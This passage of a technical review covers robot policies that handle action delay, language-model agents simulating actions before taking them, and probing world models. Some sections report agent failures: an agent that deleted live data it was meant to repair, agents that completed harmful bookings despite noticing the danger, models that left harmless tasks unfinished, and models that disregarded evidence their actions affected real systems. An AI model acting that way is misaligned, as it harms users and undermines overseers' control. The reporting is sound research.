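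On a real two-armed robot, this method completed six household and workshop tasks at the same rate even with 100 or 200 ms of added delay. Stopping to compute made the robot steadily slower as the delay grew. At the added delays, averaging overlapping chunks made the arms shake enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

The adjustment in step 3 takes extra computation, which increases the delay. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) measured a 1.79-fold increase in inference time for π0.5, enough to raise d from 3 to 6 on its robot. Agouzoul measured an increase of only 16% for SmolVLA, a smaller model that does most of its computation on images before the refinement starts.

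In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) removed the extra computation by training the policy to continue from actions the robot has already committed to. For each training example, they picked a random delay d and gave the policy the first d actions of the demonstration without noise. They added noise to the remaining actions and trained the policy to recover only those. When the robot runs, the policy receives the committed actions and produces the ones that follow.

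In simulation, the training-time version did better than the inference-time version at delays of two steps or more, and very slightly worse at shorter ones. On real robots, the two were about equally fast and successful at building boxes and making espresso, though the training-time version had a latency of 108 ms instead of 135 ms. But the training-time version requires designers to choose the range of delays before training.

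The training-time version takes essentially the augmented state as input, so the policy can learn to allow for the effects of the committed commands without predicting the state. But the image is still old, and neither version can react in the middle of a chunk.

### Predicting where the robot will be

VLASH updates the part of the stale observation that is easiest to predict, the robot's own position. Suppose the gripper is at 20 cm when the policy starts computing, and the next four committed commands each move it 1 cm. VLASH adds up the commands and gives the policy a position of 24 cm, along with the image taken at 20 cm. If the commands are target positions instead of movements, VLASH uses the last committed target as the prediction.

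Existing VLA models rely too little on the robot's position for this to work without more training. Tang and colleagues therefore trained the policy on examples that pair one image with the robot's position at several later times. The correct actions differ between those times, so the policy has to use the position to choose them.

VLASH was tested with π0.5 on two fast games. The robot returned 11 of 20 ping-pong serves with VLASH and none with the naive method, inference-time chunking or stopping to compute. At whack-a-mole, it averaged 28.8 hits per round with VLASH, 11.0 with inference-time chunking and 8.6 with the naive method. The naive method has the same inference latency as VLASH, so VLASH's gain over it must come from the predicted position and the training that goes with it.

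The prediction assumes that the robot carries out its commands exactly, but *PACT-VLA* (2026) points out that the actual position may differ. If a motor delivers only 80% of each command, the predicted position in the example will be 0.8 cm too far ahead.

### Correcting each action

*Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) introduces A2C2, which lets the robot react in the middle of a chunk. The large policy produces chunks as usual, and at every control step a much smaller network computes a correction to add to the planned action. Its inputs are the newest observation, the planned action and that action's position in the chunk. In the manipulation version, the small network also receives the instruction and some of the large policy's internal features.

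Sendai and colleagues ran the finished policy on recorded demonstrations and trained a small correction network to predict the difference between the demonstrator's action and the one the policy had planned for the same moment. The large policy needs no retraining. In the manipulation version, the correction network has 32 million parameters, compared with 450 million for the SmolVLA policy it corrects. Agouzoul timed the correction network at about 7 ms per action.

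On a set of simulated manipulation tasks with a delay of 10 steps, A2C2 raised the success rate from 64.4% to 84.2%. With no delay, the uncorrected policy succeeded 81.8% of the time when the robot executed 10 actions from each chunk and 72.2% when it executed 50. A2C2 raised the success rate with 50 actions to 81.6%.

### Agouzoul's comparison

Agouzoul implemented all four methods in a shared codebase in May 2026 and tested them on two simulated suites. Ten tasks came from Kinetix, a suite of physics tasks that require fast reactions, such as catching and balancing. The other suite, LIBERO, has 40 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, and SmolVLA was the policy for LIBERO. Delays went up to 15 steps in Kinetix and 20 in LIBERO.

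A2C2 did best on the physics tasks. With 16-action chunks and a delay of 8 steps, it solved more than 90% of them, while the naive method solved fewer than 40%. Training-time chunking beat the inference-time version at all but the shortest delays. The range of delays used in training made little difference to training-time chunking but mattered more for VLASH. With 30-action chunks, training VLASH on delays of up to 15 steps instead of 4 helped at long delays but lowered its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points at short ones.

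The table gives approximate success rates on LIBERO. The VLASH row is for the version trained on delays of up to 16 steps.

| Method | d = 0 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 61% | 10–12% |
| Inference-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time chunking | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH, given true future states | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

The VLASH result on LIBERO is an upper bound because Agouzoul followed the original VLASH code and supplied the robot's true future state, which a real robot wouldn't have. The LIBERO arm's state is given as positions but its commands are velocities, so adding the commands to the current state doesn't predict the future one. A usable version would need its own forward model of the arm. Supplying true future states hardly changed the results on the physics tasks, but Agouzoul doesn't consider this conclusive because those tasks are so different from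 LIBERO.

The true states probably help explain why VLASH did so well on LIBERO at long delays. LIBERO's objects mostly stay still until the robot touches them, so an old image remains fairly accurate and mainly the robot's position changes. In the physics tasks, the objects move as well.

Agouzoul also suggests that LIBERO's longer, 50-action chunks put both kinds of real-time chunking at a disadvantage by increasing the share of committed actions. But at any given delay, a longer chunk makes that share smaller. A likelier reason is that the robot goes longer without using a new image. In the physics tests of delay, it switched chunks about every d steps, while the general setting for LIBERO was to execute all 50 actions. Of the four methods, only A2C2 uses new images during that time. Agouzoul lists a shorter minimum of 10 actions for inference-time chunking, which may be why it led on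 LIBERO when there was no delay.

Inference-time chunking did badly at long delays in both suites. It relies on a linear approximation of the policy, which seems to become less accurate as the number of committed actions grows. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) also reports that both kinds of real-time chunking get much worse on LIBERO at high latency.

### When the surroundings move too

If a ball rolls across a table at 1 m/s and the robot takes 50 commands a second, the ball moves 8 cm during a four-step delay. VLASH gives the policy the right gripper position but an image that shows the ball 8 cm behind its actual position. The policy can partly learn to aim ahead, because the demonstrator's later actions were aimed at the ball's later position. But VLASH doesn't give the policy the image's age. The policy can estimate it roughly from how far the robot has moved since the image was taken, but not if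 the robot was standing still waiting for the ball.

*EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the surroundings as well. It compresses the features that the VLA model computes from an image. An added network with 40 million parameters serves as a small world model. It takes the compressed features and the committed actions, and predicts what the features will be when the new chunk takes over. The part of the VLA model that produces actions then uses this prediction.

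The table shows the success rate with π0.5, averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks. With no delay, π0.5 succeeded 96.8% of the time.

| Delay | VLASH | Inference-time chunking | EagleVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 97.3% | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| 5 steps | 87.2% | 91.4% | 95.1% |
| 9 steps | 50.3% | 88.9% | 95.7% |

Here VLASH did far worse than inference-time chunking at long delays, the reverse of Agouzoul's result. Agouzoul's use of true future states may explain some of the difference, and the range of delays used in training may explain more. Tang and colleagues trained VLASH on shifts of up to 3 steps in one of their LIBERO experiments. If Yang and colleagues tested a similar model, it had not been trained on a delay of 9 steps.

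EagleVLA's predictor also estimates how accurate its prediction is. When its confidence is high, the robot computes new actions from the predicted features and skips the slow processing of a new image. When confidence drops, as it did in one example during grasping and placing, the robot processes a new image. On the robot's low-power onboard computer, this cut the reaction time from 1.42 to 0.67 seconds, and faster software reduced it to 0.1 seconds. The predictor runs on its own output between images, so its errors can compound.

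On a real robot with the same kind of computer, EagleVLA folded a cloth in 8 of 10 trials. The naive method failed every time, and the robot succeeded in 7 trials when it used a powerful GPU without EagleVLA.

These tests don't show whether EagleVLA can predict objects that move on their own. LIBERO's objects and the cloth move mainly because the robot moves them, so the committed actions are a good predictor of what will happen. For a rolling ball, the predictor would also need the ball's speed, which a single image generally doesn't show. *FutureRTC* (2026) similarly adds a module that predicts the observation and the robot's state at the time of execution.

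### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) reduces the delay and trains the policy to allow for what remains. A VLA model normally refines a whole chunk over about ten passes before the robot can use any of it. RAVEL keeps a queue of future actions at different stages of refinement, so the next action is always one pass away. Each pass refines the whole queue, then the robot takes the finished action at the front and the program adds a new, fully noisy one at the back.

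RAVEL runs its slow image processing separately from the part that produces actions. Until the image processing finishes, the action part reuses the latest features, along with a number that gives their age. In training, this part learns to produce the demonstrator's current actions from features of that age. RAVEL can also include a small, fast image encoder that supplies some information from the current image.

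Knowing the age of the features matters a great deal. On a simulated benchmark with moving objects, success fell from 44.9% to 16.7% when the researchers treated each new set of features as current, ignoring the time taken to compute them. On the full benchmark, RAVEL succeeded 44.1% of the time, or 46.9% with the fast encoder, compared with 35.5% for the best existing method. VLASH scored only 18.8%, but Chen and colleagues had adapted it to a different policy and suspect that the adaptation suited it badly.

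They also tested RAVEL on a real arm, with 20 trials per method on each task.

| Method | Return a table-tennis ball | Grasp a cube on a moving belt | Put a tennis ball in a basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and compute | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Naive | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Inference-time chunking | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| VLASH | 25% | 90% | Not tested |
| RAVEL | 75% | 95% | 45% |

RAVEL's clearest advantage was at table tennis, where timing matters most. On the two moving-object tasks, RAVEL typically acted on an image 118 ms old, compared with 244 ms for VLASH and 465 ms for inference-time chunking. On the belt task, RAVEL succeeded in one more trial than VLASH. It was no more successful than the naive method at putting the tennis ball in the basket, but its movements were much smoother.

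### Which methods contain a forward model

Only VLASH and EagleVLA explicitly predict a future state. VLASH's forward model can be a simple sum of commands and covers only the robot's body. EagleVLA learns its forward model, which also covers the surroundings.

| Method | How it deals with the delay | Forward model |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time chunking | Makes the new chunk match the committed actions | None |
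| Training-time chunking | Gives the policy the committed actions as input | None |
| VLASH | Predicts the robot's position | Engineered, body only |
| A2C2 | Corrects each action using the newest observation | None |
| EagleVLA | Predicts the features of the scene | Learned |
| RAVEL | Shortens the delay and gives the policy the age of its features | None |

A2C2 and RAVEL did very well without a forward model because the delay in these tests came mostly from computation. The camera had already taken a newer image, and a small network could use it long before the large policy finished. World-action models can also use predictions to choose better actions, which is a separate benefit from compensating for delay.

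If the images arrive late, for instance because the camera sends them over a slow connection, a fast correction network has no current image to use. The agent then has to predict the present, or learn to act from old images and a record of its commands. EagleVLA's approach should be more useful in that case, though its published tests cover only inference latency. Nobody has yet compared EagleVLA, A2C2 and RAVEL on the same robot.

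A2C2 leaves the large policy unchanged, so it could also correct chunks from VLASH or from either kind of real-time chunking. Agouzoul considers such combinations promising but did not explore them fully. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) uses a world model's fast predictions to choose among several chunks proposed by the policy. Increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 20 added only about 1.2 ms to the world model's computation time, though sampling more chunks also slowed the policy. The researchers had hoped the robot would switch to a different plan when it missed a moving object, but most of the corrections were small adjustments to the existing plan.

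## Having language-model agents simulate an action before taking it

A language-model agent acts by clicking on web pages, running commands and calling software tools. Its feedback is the next page, a command's output or a tool's reply. There is usually no fixed control step, so the delay d isn't constant. One command may finish in milliseconds and the next in minutes, and some replies never arrive.

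Feedback can also be misleading. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that hand parts of a task to subagents and keep working until the results come back. In one task, the agent has already saved an agreement to buy goods for $42 when an older offer arrives. In others, the same message arrives twice or a subagent fails. All nine agents completed fewer tasks when results arrived one at a time during the work than when they arrived together at the end (26.0% against 29.7% on average). They handled repeated messages and failed subagents worst. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plans after every result improved their handling of results by only about 3 points out of 100.

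Some actions can't be undone. *InfraBench* (2026) tests agents that manage computer infrastructure, and in its logs an agent deleted live data from a database it was supposed to repair. Even with fast feedback, an agent needs to predict the effects of such an action before taking it.

### Proposing, predicting, comparing and acting

The basic loop is the same as in planning by rollouts, but the predictions are usually in words. The language model proposes several actions, such as three links it could click, and a forward model predicts the page, output or reply that each would produce. The agent takes the action with the best predicted result, then compares the prediction with what actually happens.

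*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the forward models used in this loop, which it calls text world models. They include ordinary language models given a suitable prompt, models trained on recorded actions and results, and programs written by a language model. A click may change only a few items on a web page that is thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so many systems predict only the change. The survey cites evidence that predicting only the change works about as well as predicting the full page when the agent looks a step or two ahead, but deteriorates fastest over longer plans.

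### Deleting backups when the confirmation is late

Suppose a server holds five nightly backups of 20 GB each, from Monday to Friday. A user asks an agent to free 40 GB by deleting the two oldest, and the agent sends the command "delete the two oldest backups". A minute later, the agent has received no confirmation, and its last listing still shows all five backups. The command may have run, it may be waiting in a queue, or it may have been lost. The table shows which backups will be left after each possible next step.

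| Next step | If the first command has run or will run | If the first command got lost |
|---|---|---|
| Send "delete the two oldest" again | Friday | Wednesday to Friday |
| Delete Monday's and Tuesday's by name | Wednesday to Friday | Wednesday to Friday |
| Do nothing | Wednesday to Friday | Monday to Friday |

Deleting the files by name is the only step that gives the right result in both cases. A new listing would settle the question if it showed three files, but if it showed five, the command might still be in the queue.

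To make these predictions, the agent needs the last listing and every command it has sent since. Together, these are the augmented state again. An agent that treats the old listing as current will conclude that repeating the command is safe, because that listing still has Monday's and Tuesday's files as the two oldest.

An agent can correctly predict which files a deletion will leave but fail to predict whether they will still be usable. If the backups from Wednesday to Friday store only what changed since Tuesday, deleting Tuesday's makes all three useless, and the server will still confirm that the deletion succeeded. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) recommends sorting commands into read-only, recoverable and destructive ones, running read-only checks first, and requiring a person's approval for anything destructive, however confident the agent is. The agent could also move the files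 to a holding folder for a week so they could be recovered, but that wouldn't free any space until the week was over.

### Agents that had a simulator and used it badly

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether agents benefit from a simulator that they can call like any other tool. They used nine vision-language models, which take images and text as input: four GPT models from OpenAI, two Llama 4 models from Meta and three Qwen2.5-VL models from Alibaba. On each turn, the model chose an action and decided whether to carry it out or only simulate it. The study compared three conditions:

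- Hidden: the model didn't know about the simulator, and all its actions were real.
- Optional: the prompt described the simulator and left the model to decide when to use it.
- Forced: the prompt told the model to simulate its actions before carrying them out.

The four interactive tasks were crossing a grid without falling into a hole (FrozenLake), finding a target in a realistic 3D scene, moving objects with a simulated robot arm, and pushing boxes onto marked squares (Sokoban). The simulator for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment in its current state, so simulation errors did not hold the models back. The models also answered four sets of questions about spatial relations in pictures. For these questions, the simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator that sometimes produced flawed images.

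The table gives average success on the interactive tasks and the share of attempts in which the model called the optional simulator at least once.

| Model | Success, simulator hidden | Success, simulator optional | Attempts using the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
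| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator. The paper's abstract reports a loss of up to 5%, but Llama 4 Maverick's average fell by 8 percentage points. Forcing the models to simulate lowered average success further on every task.

On the picture questions, five models called the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never called it. Average accuracy changed by at most one point. This result doesn't show whether simulation would have helped the models that hardly used it. The two Llama models give better evidence, since they used the simulator on more than a third of the questions and were no more accurate on average.

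Qian and colleagues report that agents misused the predictions about 15% of the time. In the interactive tasks, agents often repeated actions or kept replanning without making progress. In the picture questions, a vague request to the simulator produced an ambiguous image, which confused the model. Models also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it, but a simulator may produce a convincing picture of a wrong guess. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and choosing the one that best fits the evidence.

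Agents succeeded less often in attempts with more simulator calls, perhaps partly because they make more calls when they are already stuck. In the published procedure, each simulation also uses one of a limited number of turns, so some of the difference could come from agents running out of turns.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were the exceptions, with average gains of one and two points. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban. The published usage rates imply 64 attempts at each game, so the gains are about eight and five extra successes. GPT-5 called the simulator in only 13 of its FrozenLake attempts, and chance may account for part of the improvement. The results are weak evidence that stronger models make better use of a simulator.

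### Tests on newer models

Several 2026 studies tested newer models, but none repeats the comparison of hidden, optional and forced simulation. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two smaller models a limited simulator that showed only whether a proposed action was valid. They also gave the models a belief about the present that the agent could query, for instance about where a missing object might be. On BabyAI, a grid game in which the agent sees only the area in front of it, the simulator made little difference to Sonnet, probably because Sonnet rarely tried invalid actions. Access to the belief helped a good deal.

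This fits the earlier point that an agent has to estimate the present before it can simulate the future. A driver who imagines changing lanes may picture an empty lane when a car is in the blind spot. Kumar and colleagues wrote the beliefs by hand, using their knowledge of the games, so learned beliefs might help less.

Other agents face opponents, whose moves are harder to predict than how a web page will respond. In the board game Diplomacy, *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (a 2026 study of language models as event simulators) found that plans looked more successful when a language model simulated them than they were in the real game. When the model wasn't given the other players' moves, considering more candidate actions raised the predicted gain but not the actual one, another case of model exploitation.

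*CivWorldBench* (2026) found that an agent in a strategy game did better on average when language models advised it. Advice from one model corrected the agent's mistaken belief that a possible loss was certain, which saved two cities. Advice from another was to raise taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came.

### Training models to predict

A language model can learn to predict an environment's responses well without having a copy of the environment. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict the text an agent would see after each action. For most environments, they trained the models on 40,000 to 70,000 recorded runs by GPT-4o, including failures.

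The table compares the smaller trained model with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only three examples. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real text exactly, so the figures understate how often the meaning was right. The last column comes from a second test, in which agents carried out tasks in an environment simulated by the trained model and the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. It shows the success rate on replay divided by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start.

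| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Trained 7-billion-parameter model | Replay success ÷ real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (tool calls) | 0% | 48.9% | Not tested |

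The world model achieved the near-perfect scores in the first two rows with the advantage of a full description of the starting state. This description could include things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. In an unfamiliar house, neither the agent nor its model would have that information.

Shopping was harder because the model had to invent search results. Starting the simulation from real search results raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1. A designer can therefore let an agent actually run harmless searches and simulate only the steps that have consequences.

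Li and colleagues also tested simulation before an irreversible step, checking out in WebShop, which ends the task. Each time an agent was about to check out, the world model predicted whether the purchase would meet the request, and if not, the agent kept shopping. With up to four checks, the success rate rose for all seven agents tested, including from 29% to 34% for GPT-4o, from 51% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Allowing 50 checks reduced the gains for GPT-5 and Claude to about one percentage point or less. They suggest that repeated checks fill the agent's record with unfamiliar material and change how it behaves.

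### Learning to predict in order to act

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains the agent itself to predict, without adding a separate simulator. The method, called RWML, has four steps:

1. The agent attempts each training task several times, and the program records every action and the text that followed it.
2. A separate model identifies the results that are easy to predict, and the program drops most of them.
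3. Given the history and an action, the agent reasons about what will happen and writes out the expected result.
4. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, compares the prediction with the real result. The agent gets a reward of 1 if they are close enough and 0 if not.

Training needs no expert demonstrations and no information about whether the agent completed the task. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld and on τ²-Bench, where the agent uses tools to solve customers' problems. The ALFWorld agent was trained from Qwen2.5-7B and the τ²-Bench agent from Qwen3-8B.

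| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reproducing the recorded results word for word | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| RL on task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| RWML, then RL on task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

RWML improved both agents and made later training on task success more effective. The share of invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. Training the agents to reproduce the same results word for word made them worse. A control agent trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting barely improved, so the gain came from learning to predict, not just from extra practice.

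The method depends on clean data and a fairly capable starting model. Without step 2, ALFWorld success fell to 2.9%, because many of the weak agent's recorded actions were invalid and their results dominated the training. On τ²-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B had difficulty using what it had learned to make better decisions. The reward could also miss small differences that matter, since an embedding model may produce very similar embeddings for "3 files deleted" and "30 files deleted".

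### Why the findings are compatible

The agents in Qian and colleagues' study had an accurate simulator but no training in using it. They had to decide when to call it, what to simulate and how to use the result. The WebShop check removed most of those decisions by applying a fixed rule to a single kind of action. RWML removed them by building knowledge of actions' effects into the policy. Similarly, in the robot results, learning to predict video improved a policy even when the policy generated no video at run time.

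Models can also learn when to simulate. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained a language model to decide at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one or act directly. Each plan lists proposed actions and the states they should lead to. During reinforcement learning, the plans grew 22.8% longer on average, while the share of turns with planning rose by only 2 percentage points. The 30-billion-parameter version used at least a quarter fewer reasoning tokens than competing agents of similar size. The model made its own predictions, so the study doesn't show that the same training would teach a model to use an external simulator.

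An agent can also rely on a simulation only when the simulator is confident in its prediction. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts what a machine-learning experiment will print, including error messages, so that an agent can fix its code without waiting for a slow run to fail. When the prediction is uncertain, the agent runs the real experiment.

A correct prediction doesn't help if the agent ignores it. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents routine office tasks in which two harmless-looking pages together revealed a danger. For example, one page showed that a spa session used a 40 °C hot tub, and another that the client was pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. General-purpose models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families completed the harmful booking or order in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. The agents recognised the danger when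 asked about the same pages. In more than 80% of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs, the model mentioned the conflict in its reasoning before confirming the action.

Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol took harmful actions in at most 3.6% of runs. But in three of the five configurations tested, these models also left at least a third of the harmless versions unfinished. GPT-6.1 Sol on its low-effort setting took harmful actions in 3.6% of runs and completed 83.6% of the harmless tasks.

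For irreversible steps, the evidence favours a fixed rule that makes the agent simulate first and blocks the action if the prediction is bad. For quick, reversible steps, such as opening a page, it is usually better to act and look at the result. For steps in between, an untrained agent probably shouldn't have to decide for itself when to simulate.

### Keeping simulated and real results apart

An agent that simulates actions ends up with predictions and real results in the same history. In the backup example, its record might look like this:

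| Time | Action | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | List the backups | Real | Monday to Friday |
| 10:01 | Delete the two oldest | Simulated | Wednesday to Friday left, 40 GB freed |
| 10:02 | Delete the two oldest | Real | No confirmation yet |
| 10:03 | Delete Monday's and Tuesday's by name | Simulated | Wednesday to Friday left |

Without the third column, the agent could mistake the prediction at 10:01 for a confirmation and tell the user that the space is free. It could also mistake the real command at 10:02 for another simulation and send it again. The agent should therefore update its estimate of the present from real results and the commands it has sent, and keep simulated results only as predictions to check later.

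The opposite mistake, treating real consequences as simulated, can do more harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in cybersecurity tests of its models. The models were told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems they were affecting were real.

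Labels in the agent's history are therefore not enough. The program that runs the agent should record whether each action was real or simulated, instead of relying on the language model to remember. It should also isolate simulations from real systems, so that a simulated deletion can't affect the real backups even if the agent or its designers confuse simulated actions with real ones.

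## Inspecting what a forward model predicts and whether it drives behaviour

The main reason to think that a forward model makes an agent easier to inspect is that the agent can keep a log of its predictions, as in the backup example. But that claim depends on three separate questions:

1. Can people read the predictions?
2. Do the predictions cause the agent's actions?
3. Does changing a prediction change the agent's behaviour as expected?

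Whether we can read a forward model's predictions, and whether they drive behaviour, depends on how the agent uses the model. For example, the planner for the cart that had to stop close to a wall predicted that braking at once would stop the cart 8 cm from the wall, and that braking two steps later would cause a crash. Anyone can read these predictions, and they determined the planner's choice. If an engineer swapped them, the planner would choose to brake later.

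By contrast, a Dreamer-style policy does not simulate outcomes when it acts. After it brakes, a program could run the world model and show a user that the cart would otherwise have crashed. That prediction may be right, and similar simulated crashes may have taught the policy to brake. But the policy did not use this rollout to choose its action, so the rollout may not show why the policy braked, and changing it would not affect the cart.

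In this design, the policy takes as input the world model's latent state, which is an estimate of the present, but does not use the model's forecasts. If the latent state represents the cart as closer to the wall than it is, the cart will brake too early.

A planner's log also has limits. The cross-entropy search simulates thousands of sequences for each plan, too many for anyone to read, and predicted image features are unreadable without a decoder. A log from DreamSteer would show which of the 13 candidates scored best, but not why π0 proposed its five or how the value model arrived at the scores.

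### How much a plan reveals about the next actions

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) measured how well an agent's internal computations predict what it will do next. They trained four agents on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. MuZero and Thinker plan with a world model. DRC has no world model but behaves as if it plans, for instance by solving more puzzles when it has extra time to compute. IMPALA is an ordinary model-free agent.

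A separate network predicted each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, the network was correct 40% of the time when given only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when also given the rollout that MuZero had explored most. MuZero doesn't always follow that rollout because it searches again at every step. Thinker's plans improved the predictions about as much, while the internal activity of DRC and IMPALA improved them only moderately.

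The researchers also painted one empty square blue, which had no effect on the reward, and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The planners' rollouts helped with this prediction, but the internal activity of DRC and IMPALA didn't, probably because keeping track of the blue square didn't help those agents earn reward. The planners' world model, by contrast, had learned to predict the whole visible scene. This is a good argument for a separate forward model, because designers can train it to predict things that matter to people even when those things don't affect the reward.

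However, a rollout can predict an agent's actions very well without influencing them. Chung and colleagues also trained world models alongside DRC and IMPALA, then ran the trained policies inside them for five steps. These simulated runs predicted the agents' behaviour even better than the planners' own plans did, but the agents didn't use the runs to choose their actions.

The researchers made accurate modelling harder in three ways: shrinking the model, randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions, and showing the agent up to one square from its true position. Action predictions generally worsened less when they used a planner's own plan than when they used separate simulations. This makes sense because a planner acts on its plan even if the plan is wrong about the world. For predictions about the blue square, neither approach was consistently more robust.

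### Explanations that show a different world

A forward model can show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but that doesn't explain why it acted as it did. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) instead generated pictures of a world in which the agent would have chosen the action a user expected. For example, if the cart stops short of its mark because a box is on the track, the picture might show the track without the box.

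Their agent was a version of DreamerV3 with an added reverse world model, which takes an action and the state that followed it and predicts the state before. It learned from the same recordings as the forward model, played backwards. Bayes' rule shows, in simplified form, why its output reflects the agent's policy:

$$p(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \;\propto\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;p(s_t).$$

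The middle factor is the probability that the agent takes the action in that state. The reverse model therefore favours states in which the agent usually took the action during training, as well as states that were common overall. But the policy never uses the reverse model, so the pictures don't affect the agent's decisions.

The researchers tested the pictures on 70 people recruited online. Participants watched an agent in a simple 2D game fail to make coffee, or make it inefficiently, because someone had changed its surroundings. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so common sense was little help. All participants saw a video and four snapshots for each scenario, and 37 of them, chosen at random, also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. Participants then chose an object from one list of four and what had happened to it from another, so a random guess had a 1 in 16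 chance of being right.

| Change to the surroundings | Correct with pictures | Correct without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% | 11.9 |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% | 12.8 |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% | 4.4 |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% | 7.0 |
| All four | 65% | 27% | 5.1 |

The pictures made a large difference in every scenario. Participants who saw them were also more satisfied and reported a lower mental workload. They took about as long per scenario as participants who didn't see them (3.6 minutes against 3.7).

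This is good evidence that people can use such explanations to find the cause of a failure, but weaker evidence that the pictures show how the agent decides. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in surroundings that never changed, so that it would fail when something did. The generated pictures therefore probably resembled the original surroundings, and participants could spot the change by comparing the pictures with the changed surroundings. An ordinary picture of the original surroundings might have worked just as well, but the control group didn't get one. The study also didn't test whether the agents would have acted as expected in the pictured worlds.

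Participants who saw the pictures also reported more trust (p = 0.034). Both groups watched the same agents fail in the same four scenarios, so the difference can't have come from the agents' reliability. Some participants may have been rating the error reports rather than the agents, since one survey statement was about being wary of "the tool".

People's trust in an agent is justified if it rises and falls with the agent's chance of success. A study could test this by asking participants to predict whether an agent will succeed in a new situation and checking whether explanations make those predictions more accurate. Singh and colleagues suggest that users could also learn to control an agent by changing its surroundings, but they didn't test this.

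### Probes and their weakness

Many networks produce nothing that people can look at, so researchers use probes to read their internal activity. The simplest kind is a linear probe. If $h$ is a list of numbers describing the network's activity, the probe estimates a quantity such as the cart's position as

$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b,$$

and training chooses $w$ and $b$ to fit recorded examples. Researchers often score the estimates with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

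A probe can find information that the network never uses. Suppose a network's activity consists of two numbers, the cart's distance x from the mark and the brightness c of the room, and the policy commands a movement of −0.5x + 0c. A probe can read c perfectly, but changing c would never change the command. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes probes, which mainly show that information is present, from interventions on the activity, which show that the network uses it. In its example of a network trained on the moves of a board game, probes could recover the board from the network's activity, and editing that activity changed the predicted moves to suit the edited board.

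A probe may also calculate a quantity that the network itself hasn't calculated. If the cart's position is easy to calculate from the raw image, for example, a successful probe doesn't show that the network calculated it. Researchers therefore train similar probes on the raw input and on an untrained network for comparison.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) makes these comparisons for two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the video games Breakout and Pong. The table gives R² for the best linear probes on Breakout.

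| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

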